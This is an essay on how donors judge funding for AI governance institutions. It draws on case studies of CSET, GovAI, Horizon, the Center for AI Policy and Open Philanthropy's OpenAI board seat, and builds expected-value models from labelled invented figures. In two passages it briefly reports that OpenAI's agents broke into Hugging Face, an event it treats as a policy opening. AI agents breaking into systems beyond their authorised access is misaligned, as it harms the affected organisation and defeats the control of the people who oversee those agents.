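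The biggest gap is whether influence does any good. Ford and the conservative foundations knew which way they wanted the law to move. The Think Tank Initiative's funders hoped that better evidence would lead to better policy, but Taylor says they decided not to make improvement in people's lives a central question of the evaluation because it was too hard to study. In AI governance, well-informed people disagree about whether some proposed rules would reduce the danger or add to it. An institute could gain staff, reserves and the trust of both parties, then use them to help pass a law that adds to the danger.

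## What AI governance institutions did with several years of funding

BUILD and the Think Tank Initiative each funded enough organisations for evaluators to count how many had grown stronger. Only a handful of AI governance institutions have had several years of funding, and the best known are prominent partly because they did well. Donors can still learn from them what the money bought, how long results took and how much would probably have happened anyway. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) funded four of the five organisations discussed here. The fifth closed after Open Philanthropy and several other funders turned it down.

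### Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington that advises policymakers on AI and national security. In *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, Open Philanthropy explained the large sum partly by the long commitment a new centre needs. The rest of its case was mostly about the people involved. The founding director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the research organisation of the American intelligence agencies, and had already recruited a senior team that included a former CIA analyst of Chinese technology.

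Open Philanthropy also noted the risks that it might be too early to give useful advice about AI and that the centre might draw regulators' attention to the technology too soon. Matheny might also leave, in which case Open Philanthropy would have to reconsider its support. He left in 2021 for a White House post overseeing technology and national security. Dewey Murdick, who had run CSET's data science from the start, took over, and Open Philanthropy gave the centre another $38.9 million. Murdick was the kind of experienced deputy that a donor to the example institute would want to see.

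| Date | Donor | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $55M | Five years, to start the centre |
| November 2019 | Hewlett Foundation | $2M | 24 months, for work on AI and cybersecurity |
| January 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $8M | General support |
| August 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $38.9M | Three years of general support |

The second row comes from Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University*, and the last row comes from Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*. Open Philanthropy's three grants total $101.9 million. CSET put the 2021 increase at $42 million, about $3 million more than Good Ventures lists. It put its total funding for 2019 to 2025 at more than $100 million.

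By 2021 CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published over 120 reports. Murdick credited the funding, which he said let researchers choose important topics without worrying about short-term project deliverables. He said this while announcing a large gift, so some praise for the donor's methods was to be expected.

Former CSET staff had moved to the National Security Council, the White House science office and Congress. Ben Buchanan, a founding fellow, later became the White House's special adviser on AI. CSET also listed official reports that cited its research, but two of the citations were not fully independent. Matheny was a member of the National Security Commission on AI, which cited CSET, and the Center for a New American Security, a think tank which also cited it, had its own grants from Open Philanthropy. Citations by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the Congressional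 Research Service are better evidence that people outside CSET's network found its work useful, though none of the citations shows that a law changed.

It is hard to credit the grant with the most impressive careers. Matheny and Buchanan had strong records before CSET existed, and a new president took office in January 2021 with thousands of posts to fill, so Matheny would quite likely have got a senior job anyway. The grant more plausibly made a difference to the junior analysts and the reports, since no other donor had offered to pay for a team of that size.

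In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that nearly all of CSET's money still came from Open Philanthropy. After almost five years of generous funding, CSET was large but would have been in serious trouble if Open Philanthropy had stopped funding it.

### The Centre for the Governance of AI

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) has worked on the subject since 2016 and grew more slowly, inside the University of Oxford. It left the university in about 2021, and the charity Effective Ventures handled much of its administration until 2024. Its funders in 2024 included Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy and the Waking Up Foundation. GovAI's annual report for that year doesn't include the size or length of their grants, so a reader can't tell which results came from long-term, flexible funding and which from funding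 for short projects.

The report gives a fairly detailed account of what independence cost. In 2024, the centre grew from about 20 full-time staff to 30 and spent $6.07 million, about 60% of it on staff and another 13% on legal and other contract services. Its operations team more than doubled, largely to take over work that Effective Ventures had done. The centre could hardly have become independent without this spending, but a project grant with a 15% limit on overhead would have paid for very little of it.

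The centre's clearest outcome is in Europe, where Markus Anderljung, its director of policy and research, became a vice-chair in the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for the most powerful AI models. The code explains how companies can meet their duties under the AI Act. The appointment is good evidence of reputation, since public bodies give out drafting roles less freely than think tanks cite papers. But it doesn't show what Anderljung changed, because the European Commission would have produced a code without him, and several other chairs and vice-chairs worked on it. An evaluator could learn more by comparing the published drafts with the centre's earlier papers, as in the invented case of the 72-hour deadline.

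The centre also published papers with Britain's AI Security Institute on safety cases (structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough to use) and commented on companies' safety frameworks. Fellows from 2024 went to the British technology department, the European AI Office and the American Commerce Department. The fellowship is so selective that many of them would probably have found good policy jobs without it.

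In 2025, GovAI's managers planned to hire a fundraiser because they still relied on a relatively small number of donors. GovAI's board shows how few people work in this field. Helen Toner, a member in 2024, had worked at Open Philanthropy, been a GovAI research affiliate and joined CSET's founding team. She also sat on OpenAI's board for a time.

### Horizon's fellows in government

The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains people with technical knowledge and pays for them to work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. A 1970 US law allows nonprofits to pay such salaries. In 2022, before Horizon was a separate legal entity, Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Good Ventures gave $11.8 million in 2023.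 The donor therefore started with a trial and roughly quadrupled its support once fellows were in place.

Horizon's later funding is harder to trace. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile built from tax filings, lists $7.5 million in 2024 from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both manage donor-advised funds, where account holders recommend gifts but the filings name only the manager. The National Philanthropic Trust recorded the purpose of its grant as "health". Horizon may have found new donors by 2024, or an earlier donor may have started giving through one of these funds.

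Politico counted more than a dozen AI fellows from the Horizon Institute for Public Service in October 2023. By 2026 the institute had placed more than 80 fellows, mostly in AI and biotechnology policy, and was training another 35, according to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate, Accelerator Fellowship*. Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service — Fellows Placed* gives a figure of more than 150 people by December 2025, which covers all of the institute's programmes.

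A placement is an output, and what the fellow does afterwards is closer to an outcome. Horizon advertises that a large majority of its former fellows stay in policy and public service. This claim can't be compared directly with the record of TechCongress, an older programme that places technologists in Congress, because TechCongress counts only jobs in Congress, while Horizon includes think tanks and every other kind of public service. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) reports that 35 of 130 fellows (27%) had become congressional staff by December 2025. To compare the programmes, a donor would have to ask both for the same figure.

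Some fellows clearly stayed in government. The Senate Commerce Committee hired one full-time, and another, who had worked on export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, got an offer to remain in government. Their effect on policy is much less clear. Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. His office didn't respond when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with it. Many other people wanted tighter controls on chips, so the bill can't be attributed to the grant.

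### The charge of undue influence

Critics object to these placements because the fellows might influence policy in their funders' favour. Politico found Horizon fellows in the offices of the three senators who worked most closely on AI legislation with Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader. One fellow in another senator's office had come straight from OpenAI. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, said that fellows shouldn't work on subjects where their funder has policy interests. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where fellows came from. He compared the programme to a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy experts through a foundation that only looked independent.

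Some of the criticism suggested a financial motive, since Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that experts funded by Open Philanthropy would push for government licences that only the biggest companies could obtain. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that rules for the most powerful models would cost those companies the most and help smaller rivals. Both effects are possible, but the claim of a financial motive is weaker, because Moskovitz had promised to put any returns into philanthropy and a co-founder of Anthropic had publicly opposed licensing.

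The criticism about attention is harder to answer. Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, thought that Congress would hear too much about future catastrophes and too little about biased or inaccurate systems already in use. This could happen even if donors are sincere. Horizon says it doesn't screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk, but a document that Open Philanthropy updated in August 2022 said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. It also said the programme valued ideological diversity. Even without screening, people who worry about catastrophe are more likely to apply to a programme set up by others who share that worry.

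Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's executive director, told Politico that fellows do not pursue particular policy goals and that Horizon doesn't direct them to particular congressional offices. Senators' offices said their own staff supervised the fellows. By 2025 Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, and some fellows had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI. Zwetsloot also said that corporate lobbyists more easily overpower government offices that lack in-house experts, and that he hoped such fellowships would one day be unnecessary.

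That last reply is strong as long as Congress won't pay for its own experts, but it doesn't justify relying on so few donors to fund the fellows, or on donors whose names the public can't find. Lazzaro (2023), summarising Politico's findings for Fortune, wrote that the network was wielding influence covertly. That was slightly overstated, since Politico had found many of the fellows on Horizon's own website. But Horizon wouldn't tell Politico how much of its money came from Open Philanthropy, and answering would have been an easy way to address much of Skaggs's complaint.

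The critics' accounts are also useful to a donor trying to measure results, because they had no reason to flatter Horizon. They confirmed that its fellows had reached the offices where senators were writing AI bills. The critics didn't show that any senator decided differently as a result.

### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy, the advocacy group that Jason Green-Lowe ran, tried to persuade people already working in Congress. Four volunteers with no political experience launched the group in June 2023. *Introducing the Center for AI Policy and we're hiring* names Lightspeed Grants and private donors as its first funders. According to Green-Lowe, raising money was easy in 2024. Several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour call, and he spent about 80 hours finding a new employee but only one hour raising the money for the salary.

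Even so, by May 2025 the Center had ten staff, costs of $133,000 a month and $150,000 in the bank, enough to last about 1.1 months. Green-Lowe saw nothing to cut, because salaries were already well below the market rate, and when he had offered even less, the candidates had serious and obvious problems. The Center stopped most of its work in June 2025 and laid off most of its staff.

By its own account, it had done a lot in less than two years.

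| Outputs by May 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Meetings with congressional offices | 406 |
| Appearances in mainstream media | 46 |
| Events | 20 |
| Research papers | 14 |

Green-Lowe knew that these were outputs. For outcomes, he reported that three congressional offices had accepted the Center's edits to their AI bills, such as changes to strengthen a safety office or keep its officials financially independent. He wouldn't name the offices because that would have broken Washington's rules of discretion. None of the three bills passed. The Center was also the only listed endorser of a bill to help laboratories check who was buying synthetic DNA. Three other sponsors quoted its support in press releases.

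The Center endorsed Tom Kean Jr., a Republican congressman who later wrote to the heads of AI companies about their voluntary security commitments. Green-Lowe said the letter echoed wording from the Center's questionnaire for candidates. An evaluator could check this claim by comparing the two documents, but even a close match would show influence only on a letter, not on legislation.

He complained that donors had never told him what they expected. He didn't know how many bills Open Philanthropy thought the Center should have edited for $2 million, how often the press should have quoted it or what congressional staff should have been saying about it. He wrote that if he had known in 2023, he might have turned the job down or steered the Center towards the results donors wanted. The written scoring rubric he proposed was meant to make donors' expectations clear.

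The letters he received were brief. Longview told him that the Center was doing good work but that Longview's donors had more promising options in AI policy. Open Philanthropy said the Center's lobbying record was better than it had first thought, though still not good enough. It praised the Center's policy ideas but pointed out that an ordinary charity could develop them. The Center was a 501(c)(4), a type of American nonprofit that can lobby freely but can't offer donors a tax deduction. Money for such groups is scarce, and Open Philanthropy held them to an especially high standard.

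A donor could have had other reasons to decline. One former employee later wrote that the Center had hired too fast and put people in jobs that didn't suit them, and that disagreement over its direction had contributed to two founding members leaving early. Lobbying can also do lasting damage by turning AI safety into a partisan issue or putting a bad rule into law. By 2025 several other groups were lobbying on AI, some with more experienced staff, so the Center was easier to replace than it had been in 2023.

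Green-Lowe didn't expect Congress to pass the Center's model bill, which required outside audits of the most advanced AI systems, in an ordinary year. He wanted legislators to know and trust the proposal before an accident made them want to act. That plan was reasonable for an institution with five years of funding, but not for one with five weeks. Thirteen months after the Center stopped most of its work, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which was the sort of event the plan depended on. By then, most of the staff who had built the relationships in Congress were gone. Nobody knows whether the Center would have got anything passed after the break-in.

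The Center for AI Policy kept a small reserve to review bills in confidence and support a network of volunteers. It says it would need about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or $900,000, to restart. That sum would pay for a new team, which would have to rebuild the Center's relationships with congressional staff.

At least one donor ranked these organisations in roughly the opposite order to the big funders. *Where I am donating in 2024* (2024) lists CSET and Horizon among the groups its author would not fund. The author considered the Center for AI Policy one of the top candidates and gave it $10,000 in 2025. A commenter replied that the ranking was negatively correlated with the commenter's own beliefs. These people had broadly similar aims and had thought about the choice, but they disagreed about which institutions were good.

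### Open Philanthropy's seat on the OpenAI board

In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a disputed grant of $30 million in general support, spread evenly over three years. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other member would oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy wrote in *OpenAI general support* (2017) that it expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from what OpenAI did with the money.

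Open Philanthropy reasoned that a few leading AI research companies would matter enormously if transformative AI came sooner than expected, and that a funder inside one of them could respond to events nobody could plan for. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, an OpenAI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy.

Critics objected at once. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, counted the grant as larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that OpenAI was mainly getting a public endorsement from a respected safety funder. If he was right, Open Philanthropy's money bought it influence over OpenAI and also gave OpenAI influence through the endorsement.

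Open Philanthropy's position at OpenAI soon weakened. In 2019, within the three years of the grant, OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and Microsoft invested $1 billion, more than 30 times the size of the grant. Karnofsky left the board in 2021 because the Amodeis were starting Anthropic, which created a potential conflict of interest, and he endorsed Toner to replace him. In November 2023 the board, which included Toner, dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, and Toner left the board.

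Defenders of the grant to OpenAI point out that young companies routinely offer board seats to major early backers. They also say OpenAI could easily have raised the money elsewhere, but if so, it had little reason to listen to Karnofsky, who got a board seat with the grant. He may still have influenced its decisions by argument. Outsiders can't check, because supporters have mentioned legal limits on what they can say about his time there. Karnofsky has said that OpenAI set some important precedents, but he agrees that faster progress in AI leaves less time to prepare.

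Open Philanthropy had listed good questions for its reviews, including whether OpenAI was still a leading laboratory and whether the partnership had led to concrete changes in what OpenAI did. OpenAI clearly was still a leading laboratory. The prospect of concrete changes was what justified the grant, but the public still has no clear answer on whether the partnership produced any.

### What a donor would have seen after 18 months

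Suppose a donor had reviewed each organisation 18 months after it started, or 18 months after the grant in OpenAI's case, and had to decide then whether to continue funding it.

| Organisation | Review date | What was visible | What came later |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | July 2020 | A senior team, regular reports and a grant from Hewlett | Staff moved to the White House and Congress, but one donor still paid for nearly everything |
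| GovAI | About late 2017 | A few researchers at a university | 30 staff and a role in drafting a European code |
| Horizon | Autumn 2023 | More than a dozen AI fellows in place, and hostile press | More than 80 placements by 2026 |
| Center for AI Policy | December 2024 | Many meetings, a model bill and willing donors | Closure within six months |
| OpenAI | September 2018 | A nonprofit with the donor's director on its board | A for-profit arm, then the loss of the seat |

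Horizon's early results were the best guide to what followed, mostly because the later result in the table also concerns placements. Early placements predict later ones fairly well, but a donor could learn much less from them about whether the fellows would change policy, which is still unclear.

At CSET, the review would have come four months before the election that gave its people the chance to work in government. A donor could reasonably have continued funding it because the team was strong, but the team's strength was already known in January 2019, and 18 months of reports added only modestly to the evidence. GovAI's early work gave even less indication of what would follow, since the European Commission didn't propose the AI Act until 2021.

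A donor who counted outputs would have misjudged the Center for AI Policy, because it was extremely busy. Much of its founding team had already left and its donors had made no long commitments. These were better warning signs, and a donor could have discovered both with a few phone calls. A September 2018 review of the OpenAI partnership would probably have concluded that it was going to plan, because Karnofsky's board seat was secure and the company hadn't yet changed its structure.

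## Estimating what an institution is worth to a donor

A donor can roughly estimate the value of an institution whose best work may never be needed by multiplying the probability of an event that would require that work by how much the institution would help if it happened. When the Center for AI Policy ran out of money in 2025, a donor could have estimated both numbers, even though no donor could have known that AI agents would break into Hugging Face about a year later. Nearly all the disagreement about an institution's value comes from these two estimates.

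### Openings and readiness

A policy opening is a period in which a blocked decision becomes possible, for example after an accident or an election. Readiness is how many percentage points an institution adds to the chance of a better decision if an opening occurs. Suppose an accident revives a blocked bill on reporting AI incidents. If the legislature would pass a sound version 43% of the time without the example institute and 50% of the time with it, the institute's readiness is 7 points. Donors can't observe readiness directly, so they have to infer it from signs such as how often officials ask the institute for help.

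Over several years, the estimate is

expected better decisions = p × (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)

Here p is the chance of an opening in any one year, and r₁ to rₙ are the readiness in each year, written as fractions (7 points is 0.07).

The table applies this to the two ways of giving the example institute $10 million over five years, with a 20% chance of an opening each year. All the figures are invented. Project grants produce a readiness of 2 points every year, because each project provides something officials can use but leaves the institute no stronger. General support produces 1 point in the first year, when much of the money goes to hiring, and 7 points by the fifth.

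| Year | Readiness, project grants | Expected better decisions so far | Readiness, general support | Expected better decisions so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.004 | 1 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.008 | 2 | 0.006 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.012 | 4 | 0.014 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.016 | 6 | 0.026 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.020 | 7 | 0.040 |

General support produces less than the project grants over the first two years, but is ahead from the third year on. By the end, it has produced 0.04 expected better decisions against the projects' 0.02, so each expected better decision costs $250 million with general support and $500 million with projects. These costs are averages, and a donor would need to make 25 general support grants like this one to expect one better decision. A donor who reviewed the grant after two years would have spent $4 million and would calculate a cost of $667 million per expected better decision, which would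 make general support look worse than the projects.

The result depends on when openings come. If an election made the chance of an opening 40% in each of the first two years and 5% in each of the other three, the totals would be nearly equal, at 0.019 for projects and 0.0205 for general support. In the table, a decision in year 5 also counts as much as one in year 1, and anything after the grant ends is left out.

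### What the grant adds

Suppose the legislature would get the incident bill right 20% of the time without any outside advice, 40% of the time with help from other groups, which have their own drafts, and 50% of the time if the institute helped too. The institute then adds 10 points. There is also a 30% chance that another donor would have paid for the same team, which leaves 7 points for this grant. The institute's staff might sincerely value their readiness at 30 points because they compare 50% with 20%, but that difference includes the 20 points that the other groups would have added without them.

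This last adjustment is often a guess. Ackva, Phelan and colleagues (2023), who assess climate charities for the adviser Founders Pledge, say it is often hard to tell whether there is a 20% or a 60% chance that nobody else would have funded a group. In the example, the result would be 2 points at 20% and 6 at 60%. AI governance donors have a similar problem, and it is probably getting worse as more money arrives. An institute that impresses every grantmaker may have high readiness, but a grant to it may add little because someone else would have funded it.

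### The research behind the Nunn-Lugar Act

If an opening has a 20% chance of coming each year, there is about a 33% chance that none comes in five years. The institute's readiness then improves no decisions, and a donor looking back might wrongly call the money wasted. Coefficient's Luke Muehlhauser begins Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* with a case that helps explain the mistake.

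In 1991 the Soviet Union was breaking up, with more than 27,000 nuclear weapons and over a million people working at its nuclear facilities. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on preventing the spread of these weapons, and Ash Carter and his colleagues wrote a report for it. Carnegie's president arranged for them to present their findings to two senators, the Democrat Sam Nunn and the Republican Richard Lugar. Nunn later said the report had an "astounding effect" and that its supporters built a consensus in the Senate in three to four weeks. Carter stayed after a briefing to help the senators' staff draft the bill. By 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads and 926 intercontinental missiles.

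Three or four weeks is far too short to recruit a team and teach it about Soviet warheads. The foundations commissioned the report when the danger was already visible, so their grant looks more like project money than general support. But Carter ran a Harvard centre on science and international affairs founded in the 1970s, and the task force could draw on people who already knew the subject. Their knowledge would have been much less useful if the Soviet Union had held together, but paying for it would still have been sensible because donors had to decide before they knew what would happen.

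The story doesn't show how much difference the report made. According to a later book by Carter and William Perry, which Muehlhauser quotes in a footnote, the two senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme. Carter's readiness may therefore have mattered much less than Nunn's praise suggests. Muehlhauser uses the case only as an example of how much technology governance can achieve, and says he doesn't mean that AI resembles loose nuclear weapons.

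### When the favoured policy might do harm

Donors to AI governance often can't be sure that success would help, whereas Nunn and Lugar could be fairly sure that fewer unguarded warheads would be a good thing. Muehlhauser calls this "sign uncertainty" because the donor doesn't know whether the result would be positive or negative. One example is his doubt about tighter regulation in America and Europe, and another is whether to speed up AI development in general. Faster economic growth might make politics less of a fight over fixed resources, but it would also leave less time to find safeguards.

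Muehlhauser shows the effect with two imaginary grants of $1 million. One has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, so it is worth 40 units on average. The other has the same chance of success but also a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, so it is worth only 20. A donor willing to fund many grants that achieve nothing can therefore accept far fewer that do serious harm.

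Suppose each decision the example institute favours has a probability q of doing as much harm as the donor hoped it would do good, and otherwise does that good. The expected value of each decision is then (1 − q) − q, or 1 − 2q, times its value if it were certain to help.

| Chance of equal harm (q) | Value of each decision | Cost per net better decision, general support | Cost per net better decision, project grants |
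|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | $250M | $500M |
| 10% | 0.8 | $313M | $625M |
| 30% | 0.4 | $625M | $1,250M |
| 40% | 0.2 | $1,250M | $2,500M |

The expected value is zero when the chance of harm is 50%, and negative above that. A 30% chance of harm raises the cost of general support from $250 million to $625 million, the same as the cost of project grants with a 10% chance of harm. So a donor who can find clearly safe projects, such as a study of how to test AI models, might reasonably prefer them to general support for a director whose favourite policies look risky.

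However, q can change. If the institute's research lowered it from 30% to 20%, the cost would fall from $625 million to $417 million, the same drop as if the institute's readiness had risen by half. Muehlhauser's programme followed similar reasoning when it paid for research into which goals would help. Funding such research makes sense if the staff change their minds in response to it. That may be hard for an institute that has campaigned for one rule for three years, hired people who believe in it and used it to raise money.

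### Hits and return thresholds

An expected 0.04 better decisions means that the grant most likely changes nothing. Coefficient Giving accepts odds like these under an approach it calls hits-based giving, in which a few great successes make up for many failures. Holden Karnofsky explained the approach in 2016, writing that Open Philanthropy would support work more than 90% likely to fail if the expected value was high enough. He didn't require strong evidence in advance because, he argued, work with strong evidence has usually found other funders already.

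Karnofsky's examples of hits included the conservative legal movement and the research that led to the contraceptive pill. He acknowledged possible survivorship bias but noted that he hadn't picked the cases from a huge number of candidates. That is a fair point about the pill but less reassuring about policy institutes, since there have been a great many of them.

Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* is more recent and in some ways more cautious. Coefficient suspects that its models and intuitions are too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, and the paper gives this as a practical reason to prefer safer grants when a risky one looks only somewhat better on paper. Among the failures it lists is advocacy for pandemic preparedness that Coefficient funded after Covid. Despite early momentum, governments never authorised most of the proposed funding. That result makes a readiness of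 7 points easier to believe than 30.

Coefficient also uses a minimum return to decide whether a grant is good enough. Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* defines the return as

return = value of the benefits ÷ cost of the grant

One unit of value is the benefit of giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year, and a year of healthy life counts as 100,000 units. The threshold for health and wellbeing grants was about 2,000 units per dollar until July 2026, when Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced a cut to about 1,000, or a year of healthy life for every $100. Coefficient expected its donors to have more to give, and a donor with more money has to fund less cost-effective opportunities. An institute can therefore fall below the threshold one year and meet it the next without having changed.

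One of Coefficient Giving's examples is structured much like the readiness estimate. A team wanted $350,000 to develop a cheap scanner that detects lead in paint. For the scanner to matter, official bodies had to validate it, regulators in badly affected countries had to use it, and manufacturers had to sell paint with less lead. Coefficient estimated the chance of each step and concluded that the project would, on average, reduce the world's lead burden by 0.16%. That is worth about 23,000 years of healthy life, a return of around 6,500.

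A donor to AI governance can copy most of this method but will struggle with the last step, because researchers have measured the harm from lead but nobody has comparable figures for the harm an AI law would prevent. Coefficient says its methods are most developed for global health. In 2020 Muehlhauser wrote that his organisation was still working out what threshold to use for grants meant to protect the long-term future.

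The donor can still work backwards to find how much good a decision would have to do. If each better decision costs $625 million, it would need to save 6.25 million years of healthy life to meet a threshold of 1,000. About 156,000 people would lose that many years if each died 40 years early. If the decision's only benefit were to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that killed 100 million such people, it would have to reduce that risk by about 0.16 percentage points, or one in 640. A law that forced companies to fix a dangerous flaw might do that, but a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents seems much less likely to. A donor who made this calculation might reasonably ask the director what bigger decisions the institute hopes to influence.

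### How Founders Pledge compares policy groups

Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, used to estimate such effects directly. Its researchers met to score charities in "Petrov points", named after Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who recognised a false alarm of nuclear attack in 1983. One point equalled a hundred-millionth of a percent improvement in the value of the whole future for each $1 million. According to *How we use Elo ratings to evaluate long-term funding opportunities*, they gave this up because it took too long, rested on subjective guesses and was hard to explain to donors. They also worried that people who think the future is astronomically valuable can use a tiny probability of success to justify almost anything.

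They now compare charities in pairs. Their worked example compares an invented policy group, which studies biological catastrophes and briefs the American government, with an invented laboratory that develops vaccines. Both work on extreme threats, but the policy group wins because it covers all of them and influences government spending as well as spending its own money. Under a scoring system borrowed from chess, charities start with 1,000 points, winners take points from losers, and beating a highly rated charity earns more.

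The method seems good at making researchers explain a preference, but it still relies on invented numbers. Founders Pledge treats a 200-point lead as ten times the impact. Under the standard chess formula, a player with that lead is expected to score about 76%. A win shows only which charity the researchers thought was better, so the factor of ten is their own assumption. None of the three considerations in the example covers the risk of doing harm, although Founders Pledge lists avoiding harm among its criteria for grants.

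Founders Pledge often uses no numbers when it argues for specific AI policy groups. *Effective Institutions Project's work on AI governance* bases its case partly on the Project's view that many of the basic laws and norms for AI will take shape in the next few years. In the formula, this is a claim that p is high. Founders Pledge adds that, as far as it knows, no other group is trying to bring large mainstream donors together with the rest of the AI field, which is a claim about what others would have done. Neither claim comes with a probability, so a donor who disagrees cannot tell whether the disagreement matters.

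In 2026, Founders Pledge granted $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, for polling and press work to defend Britain's existing AI safety institutions while political support for them is weak. Founders Pledge argues that rebuilding these institutions later would cost far more than defending them now. That is plausible for institutions that took years to assemble, but the saving counts only if they are in danger and a small communications budget can help. Suppose, using invented figures, that an institution had a 10% chance of closing and the grant cut that to 9%. The donor would be paying $100,000 for a one-point reduction, equivalent to $10 million per institution saved, which might still be good value.

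### False precision and break-even values

A sceptic could object that these estimates present guesses as measurements, a danger Founders Pledge calls "spurious rigor". Ackva and colleagues, on its climate team, trace a policy grant through four steps. They are uncertain by a factor of about 3 about whether the money is additional, and by at least 10 about each of the others: whether advocacy changes policy, whether the policy works at home, and whether it has effects worldwide. Multiplied together, these factors make the value of a typical grant uncertain by a factor of about 3,000.

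Careful people also disagree about the same grants. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) describes how Coefficient and the charity evaluator GiveWell each assessed a sample of the other's grants. They nearly agreed about GiveWell's grants, which mostly pay for well-tested health programmes. But their estimates differed by a factor of roughly three for Coefficient's, which include many policy and research grants. Coefficient has to judge how often policy grants succeed, and GiveWell may be more sceptical of them. In the invented example, general support beats project grants by only a factor of two, which is smaller than that disagreement, so a sceptic could fairly doubt the result.

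Ackva and colleagues answer that many of the uncertainties affect every option in the same way. They think advocacy multiplies the effect of a donation by somewhere between 5 and 20, but this uncertainty doesn't matter when comparing two advocacy charities. Similarly, the chance of an opening affects both ways of funding the example institute. If it is 5% a year instead of 20%, the cost per decision (leaving harm aside) rises to $1 billion for general support and $2 billion for projects, so general support is still twice as good. Unless openings are likely to come early, a donor who has already decided to fund the institute can stop debating their probability and focus on readiness.

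The donor can also use ranges instead of single figures. Sempere (2022), in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, asked for judgements in the form "grant A is x to y times more valuable than grant B", with 90% confidence that the true value lay between x and y. For the example institute, suppose that p is between 10% and 30%, the five readiness figures add up to between 8 and 30 points, and the chance of harm is between 20% and 40%. A net better decision then costs between $185 million and $6.25 billion. The extremes are unlikely, because every guess would have to be wrong in the same direction, but the range is still too wide to treat the $625 million estimate as a fact.

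A break-even value asks how wrong an estimate would have to be to change the decision, and for the invented grant the answer is uncomfortable. The readiness figures for general support assume that the institute does get stronger. If it failed to, and stayed at 1 point every year, the five years would add up to 5 points instead of 20, against 10 for the project grants. With a chance s of getting stronger, the expected total is

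20s + 5(1 − s) = 5 + 15s

This equals 10 when s is one in three, so general support is the better choice only if s is higher. If the donor uses the Think Tank Initiative's rate of one in two, which is probably generous, the total falls from 20 points to 12.5 and the cost rises from $250 million to $400 million, before any allowance for harm. General support is still better, but by 25% instead of 100%.

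Hiring delays could also change the result. If hiring ran a year late, readiness would be 1, 1, 2, 4 and 6, a total of 14, and general support would still be the better choice. If it ran two years late, the total would be 9 and the projects would be better. Grantmakers' timelines are often too optimistic, so the donor has good reason to ask how many of the new staff the director could hire in the first six months.

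GiveWell (2017) builds models despite their limits mainly because the models help it compare grants and building them helps it think through the relevant issues. Both reasons apply here. In this example, the choice between general support and project funding depends much more on whether the director can hire good people quickly than on how likely an AI accident is. A donor might have assumed the opposite before doing the sums, and can investigate the director's ability to hire with a few phone calls.

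## Whether returns compound, and how long a donor should count them

The estimate that ranked general support above project grants for the example institute weighted all five years equally and excluded later benefits. That omits much of the benefit if existing capacity helps the institute build more, but it may include readiness that is never used if transformative AI arrives in the third year. A donor therefore needs some idea of what happens to capacity after funding ends and how long the institute's work is likely to matter.

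### Lasting gains and compounding gains

A lasting gain keeps its value after the donor has paid for it. Once the example institute has written instructions for correcting a published error, staff can follow them for years, but the instructions don't lead to more instructions. A compounding return produces further gains, as when people the institute has trained go on to train others.

A simple model covers both:

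next year's capacity = this year's capacity − decay + growth from existing capacity + what new money buys

With d for the share of capacity lost each year, g for the share that existing capacity adds and b for what new money buys, this becomes

Cₜ₊₁ = (1 + g − d)Cₜ + b

Capacity compounds only if g is larger than d. If they are equal, the gain lasts, and if g is smaller, it fades.

Suppose a grant buys 20 units of capacity a year for five years and then stops, and 15% of capacity decays each year. The table shows only the capacity from this grant. All the figures are invented.

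| Growth from existing capacity (g) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (fades) | 20 | 37 | 51 | 64 | 74 | 33 |
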